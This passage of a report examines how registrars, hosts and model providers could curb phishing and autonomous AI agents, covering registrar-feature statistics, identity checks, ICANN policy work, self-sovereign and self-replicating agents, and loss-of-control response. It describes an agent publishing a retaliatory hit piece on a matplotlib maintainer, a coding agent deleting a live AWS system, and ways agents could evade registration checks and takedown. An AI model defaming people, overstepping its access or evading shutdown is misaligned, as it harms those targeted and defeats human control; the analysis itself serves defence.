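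The main analysis is a regression over 1,066 pairs of registrar and top-level domain, such as NameSilo and .top, which had 1,807 phishing domains. The regression estimates how the number of malicious domains changes with each feature, holding the others constant. It covers 14,474 of the 28,000 domains, because price data existed for only some registrars. A second regression adds about 15,400 ordinary domains from the same months and estimates which features make a domain more likely to be malicious.

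| Feature | Number of malicious domains | Odds that a domain is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| API for registering domains or opening accounts | +401% | No clear difference |
| Free DNS service | +205% | No clear difference |
| Free web hosting | +88% | No clear difference |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% | +1.3% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% | No clear difference |
| Each dollar off the ordinary price | +6.6% | No clear difference |
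| Strict restrictions on who can register | −63% | −19% |
| Email or phone checked before purchase | −70% | No clear difference |
| Bank transfer accepted | −74% | No clear difference |
| Free security certificates | −81% | No clear difference |

The API result matters most for AI agents, because an API is the easiest way for software to buy a domain. Registrars that offered one had about five times as many malicious domains as those that didn't. The main regression doesn't include the registrar's size. Large registrars may be more likely to offer APIs, and they sell more domains of every kind, so size could explain part of the difference. The second regression showed no clear sign that API access attracts phishers more than other customers. Closing APIs to everyone would therefore inconvenience many honest buyers, including people who use agents to set up ordinary websites.

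Some of the other percentages are also unreliable. Free web hosting was available for only 254 of the 14,474 domains. Phishers have good reason to want free certificates, so the 81 percent reduction probably reflects something else about the registrars that provide them. Only discounts and restrictions had a clear effect in both regressions, and the direction of these effects is more believable than their size, because the two estimates for discounts are far apart. If each dollar added 49 percent, a $10 discount would multiply the number of malicious domains by more than 50, whereas in the second regression the odds increase by about 14 percent.

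All of these results are associations. They also measure where phishers register domains rather than how much phishing takes place. If a strict registrar drives phishers to a competitor, its own record improves but the public is no safer.

Takedown speed made almost no difference to where phishers registered their domains. Nosyk and colleagues also reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars to test whether complaints speed up suspension. The reported domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average and the unreported ones for 61. The registrars may have subscribed to the same phishing feeds, in which case the complaints would have given them no new information.

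The sample contains only domains that someone suspended within a month, so the study couldn't have detected a preference for registrars that never act. Phishers may well have that preference, so the finding doesn't show that they are indifferent to takedown. It is more informative about registrars that do act. Whether they take one hour or five, a phisher may already have collected enough passwords to make a profit.

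### Limits on new accounts

Registrars could limit full API access to customers with a good record. GoDaddy's API was unrestricted during the study. By mid-2024, the company had reserved some features for members of its discount club or customers with a minimum number of domains, which was 50 for the feature that checks whether a name is available. Nosyk and colleagues write that the effect on abuse is still unknown. A customer can also meet the minimum by buying more domains, even without a good record. Nearly half of the malicious domains in the study cost $2 or less, and at that price a phisher could buy 50 for $100 or less.

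CleanDNS, a company that handles abuse reports, prefers limits based on an account's age and history of abuse, according to ICANN's summary of public comments (2025). For example, a registrar might let a new customer buy five domains in the first week and lift the limit after a month without trouble. The fake bank in the last section needed 19 domains a day because its operator rebuilt it so often. Under this limit, the operator would need about 27 new accounts a week.

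Such a limit wouldn't affect someone who wants one domain for a bakery, but it would be a nuisance for a web design agency or a company launching several brands. It would intrude little on privacy, because the registrar can rely on records it already has. The same consultation raised the question of how registrants from the "global majority", roughly the countries outside Europe and North America, could show that they were trustworthy without an excessive burden.

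The main weakness of the limit is that an operator can divide purchases among many accounts. Four of the 31 registrars in the INFERMAL study let software create accounts, either under an existing customer or as members of an existing organisation. An operator can also use stolen or second-hand accounts. One of the two registrars that blocked the Facebook name still let an older account add it to the cart, so whoever controls an old account may inherit its good reputation.

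The limit would also have to be low. A 2013 study cited by Nosyk and colleagues found that spammers registered 80 percent of their domains in groups but only 10 percent in batches of more than 200, so a limit of 200 would have missed most of the domains.

### Verified identity

Punktum dk, the registry for Denmark's .dk domain, verifies the identity of the people who register domains. People in Denmark can prove their identity with the national electronic ID, so the check takes an honest Danish buyer little time. An agent couldn't pass the check by inventing a name and address, though it could buy the domain once a person had completed the check.

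Nosyk and colleagues don't estimate the effect of the Danish checks separately. Their category of strict restrictions combines identity checks with other rules, such as requiring a local address or membership of a profession, so the 63 percent reduction applies to the whole group. Norway's registry also verifies identity, and it limits how many .no domains one holder can have. Speakers at a conference session called this approach effective in reducing abuse, according to Digital Watch's *WS #280 the DNS Trust Horizon Safeguarding Digital Identity*. If they are right, the limit may account for as much of the reduction as the identity check.

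The European Union's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on cybersecurity, requires much less than Denmark does. Article 28 requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete data on domain holders, including a name, an email address and a phone number. They must also have and publish procedures for verifying the data. The directive's introductory text says they should verify at least one means of contact, but the directive doesn't require them to see a passport. Member states can require more when they turn the directive into national law. Where a state doesn't, an agent with a working mailbox might pass the check.

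Article 28 may help investigators more than it deters buyers, because registries and registrars must answer a justified request for a holder's data within 72 hours. Access is less certain elsewhere. According to Webhosting.today, it has been unresolved who can see private registration data since 2018, when European privacy law led registrars to hide most of it. Collecting identity documents also creates a target for thieves, and people who publish anonymously for good reasons have to trust every company that holds a copy. Some honest people have no document that a foreign registrar will accept.

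Nosyk and colleagues expect that if every registry adopted these checks, phishers might turn to identity theft or break into legitimate websites. In three malicious campaigns under .eu, the buyers carelessly gave street addresses that didn't exist in the country they had named. A simple database lookup would catch that, but an agent could easily choose a real address.

Criminals can also borrow a domain from someone who has passed the check. *Moving Beyond Associated Domain Checks*, by Alvarez and Hughes, describes criminals who lease or otherwise use parked domains (registered names with no real site, often filled with adverts) for as little as an hour. By the time the registrar looks, the name shows a harmless parking page again. Alvarez and Hughes want ICANN to ban short-term leasing. A ban would give registrars a reason to act against the holder, but they would still have to discover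 a brief, private arrangement.

A registrar could reserve identity checks for risky purchases. Porkbun, for example, warned customers who paid in cryptocurrency that it might verify their identity to keep out phishing sites and fake shops. Only 167 of the 14,474 malicious domains came from Porkbun, but Nosyk and colleagues don't compare that number with Porkbun's total sales, so the warning may not be why it is low. Porkbun later handed its cryptocurrency payments to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and removed the warning from its site.

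### Higher prices and paperwork

China's .cn is the best-known case of a registry that made its domains harder to buy. It raised the minimum price from between 12 and 15 cents to $10 and required formal documents from individual buyers. Research that Nosyk and colleagues cite found far fewer spam domains under .cn afterwards, but the spammers switched to other endings, so at least part of the problem moved to other registries. Because .cn changed both the price and the paperwork, the case can't show which of them drove the spammers away.

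The main INFERMAL regression suggests that price alone would have had some effect. If the association with ordinary prices holds over the whole range, a $10 increase goes with about half as many malicious domains. Making domains free may increase the number by much more. An earlier study found 331 times as many phishing domains under endings where names were free as under those where they cost money.

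A higher price should deter someone who sends spam from thousands of domains more than someone who runs a fake bank. Even at $10 each, the money from a single phishing victim can pay for dozens of domains. Someone using a stolen card may not care about the price at all. One phisher registered usps.bar, which resembles the US Postal Service's name, at a registrar that charged $69. But honest owners would pay the increase every year.

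Cutting first-year discounts would be better targeted than raising prices for everyone. Phishers seldom keep a domain long enough to renew it, so a registrar could move the discount to the first renewal, and honest customers would still get the saving a year later. Limiting a discount to one domain per customer seems less promising, because 4,423 of the malicious domains were on sale under that condition. An operator can get around the limit by opening another account under another name.

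Paperwork has the same weakness as other identity checks, because someone can upload a stolen passport scan. It also takes up the time of honest buyers, who may choose a domain ending with fewer checks. A registry that requires paperwork when others don't therefore risks losing good customers along with bad ones.

### Faster contact checks

ICANN gives registrars 15 days after a registration to verify the buyer's email address or phone number. The phishing domains in the INFERMAL test stayed up for an average of little more than an hour after they appeared in a feed, so the fake bank's phishing campaign could be over long before the deadline.

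ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) wants to re-examine the 15 days. In May 2026, its chair asked for talks with ICANN's board and the GNSO (GAC, *DNS Abuse Mitigation*). The GNSO Council's liaison to the GAC said the governments' questions for the June meeting arrived too late for Council members to consult their groups properly (GNSO Council minutes, 2026).

A shorter verification deadline would change little at many registrars. In the INFERMAL tests, 26 of 31 registrars already sent a confirmation email when someone opened an account or before the purchase, but only six checked that a phone number worked. Registrars that verified an email address or phone number had 70 percent fewer malicious domains in the main regression, but a second regression found no clear difference between malicious and ordinary domains.

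Honest buyers would barely notice a confirmation email. A phone check reveals more about them and excludes people who can't receive the message, but it should also cost a phisher more to pass repeatedly. Nosyk and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can get disposable email addresses and temporary phone numbers. An agent with access to the mailbox can click the link itself, and an honest person's agent might do the same. The check confirms that someone or something is reading the messages, so it helps catch typing errors and invented addresses but is weak evidence that a responsible person exists.

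### Delayed activation

In the last section's model, a one-hour wait before a new domain starts working nearly halved the time that a quickly rebuilt site was reachable. Making every buyer wait would be simple, and most people planning a website could accept an hour. The wait would be more annoying for a business replacing a broken site, or for someone who has asked an agent to put a page online before a meeting.

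Registries can also delay only names that look suspicious. The .eu, .nl and .be registries use machine learning to flag such names at registration, before they enter the zone file. Research on .eu linked 80 percent of malicious registrations to 20 campaigns, so software has patterns to learn from. But attackers can hide those patterns by spreading their purchases over several days with breaks in between. An agent could easily follow such a schedule and keep the domains in reserve.

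Targeted delay spares most honest buyers, but mistakes are likely when a legitimate name looks odd. The name of a bank's new campaign site, for example, might contain the same words as a phishing domain. The registry also has to decide what to do with a name it has flagged. If it releases the name after an hour without reviewing it, the delay mainly affects operators who have no spare domains. If it asks for proof of identity, the buyer has to give up some privacy, and a criminal with stolen documents may get through. A convincing stolen identity might even prevent the flag by making the purchase look ordinary.

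### Credentials that lead to a person

A buyer could also prove once that a person is responsible for an agent, and let the agent show that proof to each seller. The protocol Cloudflare designed with Stripe works roughly this way, since Stripe vouches for the logged-in user. In a more general version, a bank, payment company or public authority would verify someone's identity and issue a digital credential. The agent would present this credential when buying a domain, and the registrar would check the issuer's signature.

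Such a credential could make it harder to divide purchases among many accounts. If an agent opened 50 accounts with the same credential, the registrar could see that one person was responsible for all of them, so a limit on new customers would apply to that person rather than to each account. An honest buyer would not have to send identity documents to every seller. None of the 73 features in the INFERMAL study resembles an agent credential, so the study does not estimate how much abuse one would prevent.

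A credential's effect on privacy depends on its design. If every registrar sees the same identifier for a customer, the registrars could combine their records and track that customer's purchases across the internet. The issuer could avoid this by giving each registrar a different identifier for the same person. But then an operator banned by one registrar could go to another, which could not tell from the credential that this was the same person. The issuer could still link the two identifiers, and someone would have to decide when it should.

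A credential is only as trustworthy as the account behind it. A thief who takes over someone's payment account can have an agent buy domains in the victim's name. A person short of money might rent out their verified identity, as people already do with bank accounts. An attacker could also trick an honest person's agent into buying a domain, and investigators who traced the credential would then find someone who knew nothing about the purchase.

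Unlike takedown, credentials can expire, which would help with an ownerless agent that does nothing abusive, such as the imagined translation seller. If the credential required the operator to confirm once a year that the agent was still theirs, the agent could no longer renew its domain after the operator disappeared. This would work only if registrars demanded a credential at renewal as well as at sign-up. Even then, the agent might have prepaid, since registrars commonly sell generic domains for up to ten years at a time, or it might move to a seller that accepts payment from a wallet without asking who owns it.

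### ICANN's work on API access

ICANN has discussed bulk domain registration for years without setting a limit. In 2023, its compliance department told the GNSO Council that ICANN's contracts contained no rules on the practice and that it didn't collect data on it. A GNSO team concluded that the subject wasn't ready for binding policy, partly because bulk registration had no clear definition. According to the GAC, the team thought other ways of getting to know customers were more efficient.

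The INFERMAL results helped to revive the subject. ICANN's issue report (2025) cites the study as evidence that giving new users access to batch-registration tools with too few checks can lead to more abuse. On 11 December 2025, the GNSO Council voted for two policy processes, one on checking a customer's other domains and one on API access. It put off the second until the first had made enough progress.

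By 13 August 2026, the GNSO Council was still preparing the charter, the document that sets out what a working group should study. The latest draft had broadened the focus from APIs to access to domain registrations "at scale". The ICANN Business Constituency objected that this could cover resellers' systems, plugins and other automated tools, and asked to return to the earlier draft. The registries generally preferred the new one. The Council agreed to set up a drafting team, which was due to start in the week of 24 August, according to the Council's minutes.

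For AI agents, the broader wording seems more sensible. An agent can buy domains through an ordinary browser, a reseller or a website builder, so a rule that covered only registrars' APIs would be easy to avoid. But the drafters will again have to define what counts as a large number, the problem that stopped the work in 2023. Any such rule would also not cover small purchases, though a fake bank can start with one domain.

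Binding rules are a long way off. Before either process had begun, the ICANN Business Constituency's *BC Comment on The Preliminary Issue Report* (2025) predicted that enforceable results would probably take two years or more. The first process took about five months from its opening meeting in March 2026 to a draft report, and it isn't finished. If the second takes as long, registrars probably won't have to comply before 2028. The governments want rules on API access in force before the next group of new domain endings, for which ICANN began accepting applications on 30 April 2026. In the meantime, each registrar can decide how many domains a new customer's software may buy.

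## Can these companies stop the agent itself?

When a registrar suspends the fake bank's domain, the agent that built the site may still be running on a server the registrar knows nothing about. A host can shut down an agent on its own machines, and a model provider can cut off an agent that depends on its model. Registrars and CDNs usually can't do either, though their records may help investigators find the operator.

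### Site, agent, model and operator

Victims see only the operation's public site. The agent itself is a program that keeps track of the task, sends each step to a model and uses its tools to carry out the reply. It can call a commercial model over the internet or run its own copy of an open model, whose files anyone can download. The operator gives the instructions and normally pays the bills.

Stopping one part of the operation may leave the others working. If a model provider closes the fake bank's account, the agent can't work out what to do next, but an ordinary web server can keep showing the login page and saving passwords.

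| Company | Public site | Running agent | Model | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar or registry | Can suspend the domain | Out of reach | Out of reach | Registrar has account and payment records |
| CDN | Can block visitors or warn them | Out of reach, unless it runs on the CDN's own platform | Out of reach | Has account records and the origin server's address |
| Host | Can remove a site on its servers | Can switch off an agent on its servers | Can delete a copy on its servers | Has account records and perhaps the agent's files |
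| Model provider | Out of reach | Can leave it without a model | Can withdraw access | Has account records and perhaps the agent's requests |
| Home internet provider | Can disconnect a site on the customer's line | Can disconnect it, but not switch it off | Out of reach | Has the subscriber's name and address |

### An agent on a rented server

Suppose the fake bank's operator rents a server and installs an agent on it. The agent maintains the site, answers emails from victims and buys a new domain whenever a registrar suspends the old one. It calls a commercial model for each decision.

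A suspension takes the site offline but leaves the agent running, and the agent can try to work around it. Closing the server stops both the site and the agent, and the host's customer loses the agent's notes, passwords and model key unless there is a copy elsewhere. The agent then stays off unless someone or something notices and restarts it. The man in TrendAI's logs had everything his agent needed in three short text files, so an operator who has kept such files can recover quickly.

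The model provider can stop the agent without knowing where the server is. It may also have a record of the agent's requests, which could show what the operator asked for. But it probably won't hear about the fraud from the real bank, because nothing on a phishing page shows which model built it. The host has a better chance of identifying the provider, since the server's files or network traffic may reveal it. Unless the host tells the provider, the model account stays open and the operator can use it with another server.

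### An agent on the operator's own hardware

An operator could run an open model on a computer at home and rent only a domain name. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, while running it takes only a few. The files of the top open models total around a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett concludes that if a dangerous model's files became public and the model could run on a small, unmonitored group of chips, stopping people from using it could be effectively impossible.

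If the registrar suspends the domain, the site becomes unreachable, but everything else keeps running, so the agent can still log in to other services and send messages. The agent has no hosting provider that could shut down its server and no model provider that could revoke its key.

The operator is easier to find, however. The domain's records lead to the home connection's IP address, or to a CDN that has it on record. The internet provider can match the address to a subscriber, but will normally require a legal order before disclosing the name. Police who seize the computer then have the site, the agent and one copy of the model. An operator who rents a remote server with cryptocurrency gives the companies more ways to stop the agent, but may be harder to identify.

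### What a self-sovereign agent would be

Qu and colleagues consider an agent that would no longer need an operator. They define this "self-sovereign agent" as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources to sustain itself, and plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Losing a domain or a host would affect the agent's four properties very differently.

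| Property | Definition | Loss of the domain | Loss of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Works without real-time human oversight | Little effect | Work stops unless a copy is running elsewhere |
| Resource autonomy | Gets, manages and spends enough to keep running | Ends income from its own site | Ends all income until a copy runs elsewhere |
| Persistence | Can continue on other infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut it down | Little effect | Tests this property directly |
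| Adaptive capability | Changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change | May need it to find other income | No use unless a copy is still running |

The effect on income depends on where the agent earns it. Suppose the imagined agent that sells translations from its own website takes in $20 a day, spends $12 a day on its server and model, and has $60 saved. If a registrar suspends the domain, the agent's savings last five days while it looks for customers some other way. A replacement domain may not bring back its old customers. If the host closes the server instead, the agent stops at once with the $60 unspent.

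Most of the earning methods that Qu and colleagues discuss, such as freelance work, blogging on someone else's platform and financial trading, don't require an agent to have its own domain. Losing a marketplace or exchange account would hurt those agents far more than losing a website.

Qu and colleagues divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money, so revoking the agent's credentials stops it. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host or on an account with an identity check, so the host can stop it however much money it has. Level 3 agents can replace lost copies, and Level 4 agents can also adapt when companies change their defences. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent currently exists, and they attribute this partly to the difficulty of earning enough money.

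Their condition for reaching Level 3 is that new copies appear faster than companies take old ones down. A standard probability model shows what this would mean. Suppose each copy produces another at an average rate *s*, and companies remove each copy at an average rate *t*. If *s* is greater than *t*, the number of copies grows on average, but the whole group can still die out through bad luck:

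chance of dying out = (*t* / *s*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of copies at the start

If *s* is twice *t*, a single copy has a 50 percent chance of dying out, and the chance that ten copies all die out is about one in 1,000.

The formula treats each removal as a separate event, which would be wrong for most agents today. If ten copies share a model account, the provider can disable all ten by closing it. The self-renting video servers that Dogariu and Pouwelse tested were similarly vulnerable because they all depended on the same marketplace and code repository. A company that finds a shared account can therefore do more by closing it than by shutting down servers one at a time.

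Money may be another shared weakness. Services such as Conway Cloud accept stablecoins, and the companies that issue stablecoins can freeze particular balances, although Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. Qu and colleagues also expect early developers to prefer sharing a wallet with the agent or taking a cut of its surplus. Payments to a developer would give investigators a trail to follow.

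Qu and colleagues argue that central control by companies and governments affects how common self-sovereign agents will be, but not whether they can exist. They add that account suspensions give developers a reason to make agents less dependent on any one platform. Both points are plausible, but how common these agents are matters a great deal to the public. Qu and colleagues answer that even a few could do outsized harm, as early malware and botnets did.

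### Agents with wallets outside the laboratory

Spore.fun, an experiment launched in December 2024, came closer to this than most projects. Each of its agents issued a cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and used the proceeds to rent computing power. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent created offspring. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) examines the agents through their posts, blockchain records and interviews with two of the developers.

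They count 13 descendants across four generations. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

This record doesn't show that hosts or registrars can stop such agents. The experiment's rules made an agent destroy itself if its token did too badly, and rival trading bots wiped out a generation by buying up new tokens as soon as they appeared. But the agents needed help from their developers, who wrote new code to protect later generations from the bots. The developers also had a kill switch.

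The agents ran inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer chip that hide a program's data even from the machine's owner. This would stop a host from reading an agent's files, but the host could still cut the power. Hu and Rong found that the agents still depended on other companies despite this protection. X, for example, limits how often an account can post and requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools. Hu and Rong also name domain registrars and trading venues among the gatekeepers that could end a line of agents.

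Other real-world incidents involve agents with ordinary owners. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Because the agent was working inside its owner's systems with permission, outside companies had nothing to take down, and the remedy was to restrict its access.

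### Responding to a loss of control

Researchers have begun to plan for a much worse case, loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A phishing agent that its operator has forgotten to switch off wouldn't meet that definition, but infrastructure companies would face much the same tasks in both cases: finding the agent, saving the evidence and stopping every part of it.

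*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests finding an agent by tracing it to its hardware, for example through its IP address. It also proposes strong identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, so that a runaway system can't easily acquire more resources. In the paper's optimistic scenario, the system has reached only a few data centres, which authorities can locate and shut down. The paper warns that finding the system could be "very difficult or effectively impossible" if many copies run on home computers or a botnet.

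Bollinger and colleagues suggest that outsiders could also check historical DNS records and public logs of website certificates, which might show an agent making unexpected connections or copying itself to new servers. They rate the feasibility of detecting this as low for outsiders but high for anyone with regulatory access to companies' data. Unusual computing bills and purchases could provide more clues. Cloud companies and model providers can see the most useful traces, but they aren't the organisations now watching for AI safety risks, so Bollinger and colleagues want formal arrangements for sharing data with independent monitors.

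False alarms would be a serious problem. A customer's spending might triple overnight because an agent is out of control or because an online shop is having a sale. If a host had a million customers and one runaway agent, and its software wrongly flagged only one customer in 1,000, staff would have to examine about 1,000 innocent customers along with the agent. Checking for round-the-clock activity wouldn't narrow the list much, since ordinary software also runs at night. Sharing all those customers' bills with outside monitors would also be a considerable intrusion.

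If a host switches off the agent and deletes the server as soon as it finds them, it could destroy the instructions and logs on the disk. It would be better to disconnect the server from the internet, copy the disk and then close the account. The model provider and registrar would need to keep their records too. In the United States, if government investigators ask before the data is deleted, they can require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once, while they seek the legal order they need to see those records.

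The companies also have to act together. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat permanently. Lifting containment too early could undo the effort, because dormant copies might remain on other devices. For a smaller incident, this implies that a host that finds one server clean should still check with the model provider and any other hosts involved before reopening the customer's account.

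Some of this could be automatic. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which halt a system until a person has checked it, as stock exchanges halt trading after a crash. Stripe's default spending limit for agents is a modest version. Gruetzemacher thinks such measures are politically easy to adopt. They would become harder to defend if a badly set limit took a hospital's website offline.

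The most severe proposals, such as shutting down national networks and power supplies, go far beyond anything a registrar or host could do. Barnett doubts that even measures on that scale would reliably stop a dangerous future system that can copy itself and adapt. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and acquire resources by themselves, though they thought systems were rapidly getting closer. Until systems have those abilities, an agent's need for accounts, payments and maintenance gives companies more opportunities to stop it than the gloomier forecasts suggest.

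### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

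In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show who had the idea to retaliate. Shambaugh accepted that a person might have told the agent to do it.

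The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, described the project as a social experiment, and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. There is reason to be cautious about such claims, since 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity posing as impressive AI behaviour.

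No single company could see the whole operation. The agent's code submissions, and at least the source files of its website, were on GitHub. The agent ran on a virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so closing one model account would probably have left it with others. GitHub could have closed the agent's account and removed the files. That would have taken away its main outlet, but the program would still have been running on the virtual machine.

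Users can report an account that breaks GitHub's rules, as GitHub's *Reporting abuse or spam* explains. It isn't clear whether GitHub acted in this case. About a week after the post, Shambaugh wrote that the agent was still trying to submit code to other projects and that nobody had claimed it. A domain complaint would have been a poor fit, because a personal attack isn't DNS abuse under ICANN's contracts.

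The operator eventually stopped the agent. Its GitHub profile carried a notice that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). These deletions probably also destroyed evidence. Shambaugh had asked to see the history of the file that defined the agent's personality, which both the operator and the agent could edit. That history might have shown whether the operator had told the agent to attack people. A Hacker News commenter who appears to be Shambaugh had asked for the agent's GitHub activity to stop but for its posts to stay up as a record.

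### When the operator has died or left

Rathbun's operator kept quiet for days, so the agent looked as if it had no operator. A host may be unable to tell a silent operator from a dead one. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes three ways an agent could lose its operator: the person dies, loses the keys that control the agent, or belongs to an online organisation that falls apart. The paper is speculative design, so it helps to identify problems but is not evidence that such agents are common.

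Suppose the operator of the translation agent dies, and a customer complains that the agent has published a confidential document on its website. The host forwards the complaint to the email address on the account, where it may go unread or the agent may send a polite reply. To find out whether a person is still in charge, the host could ask the account holder to phone or confirm their identity by a reasonable deadline, and treat silence as a sign that nobody is.

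The host's options depend mainly on its contract and on whether the material is illegal. The host's duties over illegal material, under laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, continue after the customer dies. The host can normally also suspend an account for unpaid bills or a breach of its terms. If the agent is lawful and keeps paying, the host generally has no duty to shut it down, though many contracts let either side end the service with notice.

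If the operator dies, the agent's money would in most legal systems go to the operator's estate rather than to the host, and so would the contract, unless it ends at death. The host should therefore try to reach the heirs or executor and give them time to respond. If it has to act sooner, it should keep a copy of the files. It shouldn't use a wallet key it finds on the server to empty the agent's wallet. A court or the police would have to decide what happens to the money.

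Many abandoned agents would stop on their own. If an agent pays with its operator's card, the bank will eventually cancel the card and the host will close the account. An agent with its own wallet could last longer, but either it or someone else would have to deal with expired passwords, retired models and broken software. Hu and Fangting suggest that running out of money never kills an agent on a blockchain, because anyone can revive it by adding more. That wouldn't work for an agent on an ordinary rented server, since hosts usually delete a customer's files some time after the payments stop.

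Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine them or order them to carry insurance. They worry that people would use this status to escape blame, so they would still hold liable anyone who helps deploy an agent or profits from it. Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir, but their exercise ends with an agent that meets the requirement through a fake human.

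As a simpler first step, a host could ask customers who run unattended agents for a second contact. If the operator stopped answering, the host could call that person before deciding whether to switch the agent off.
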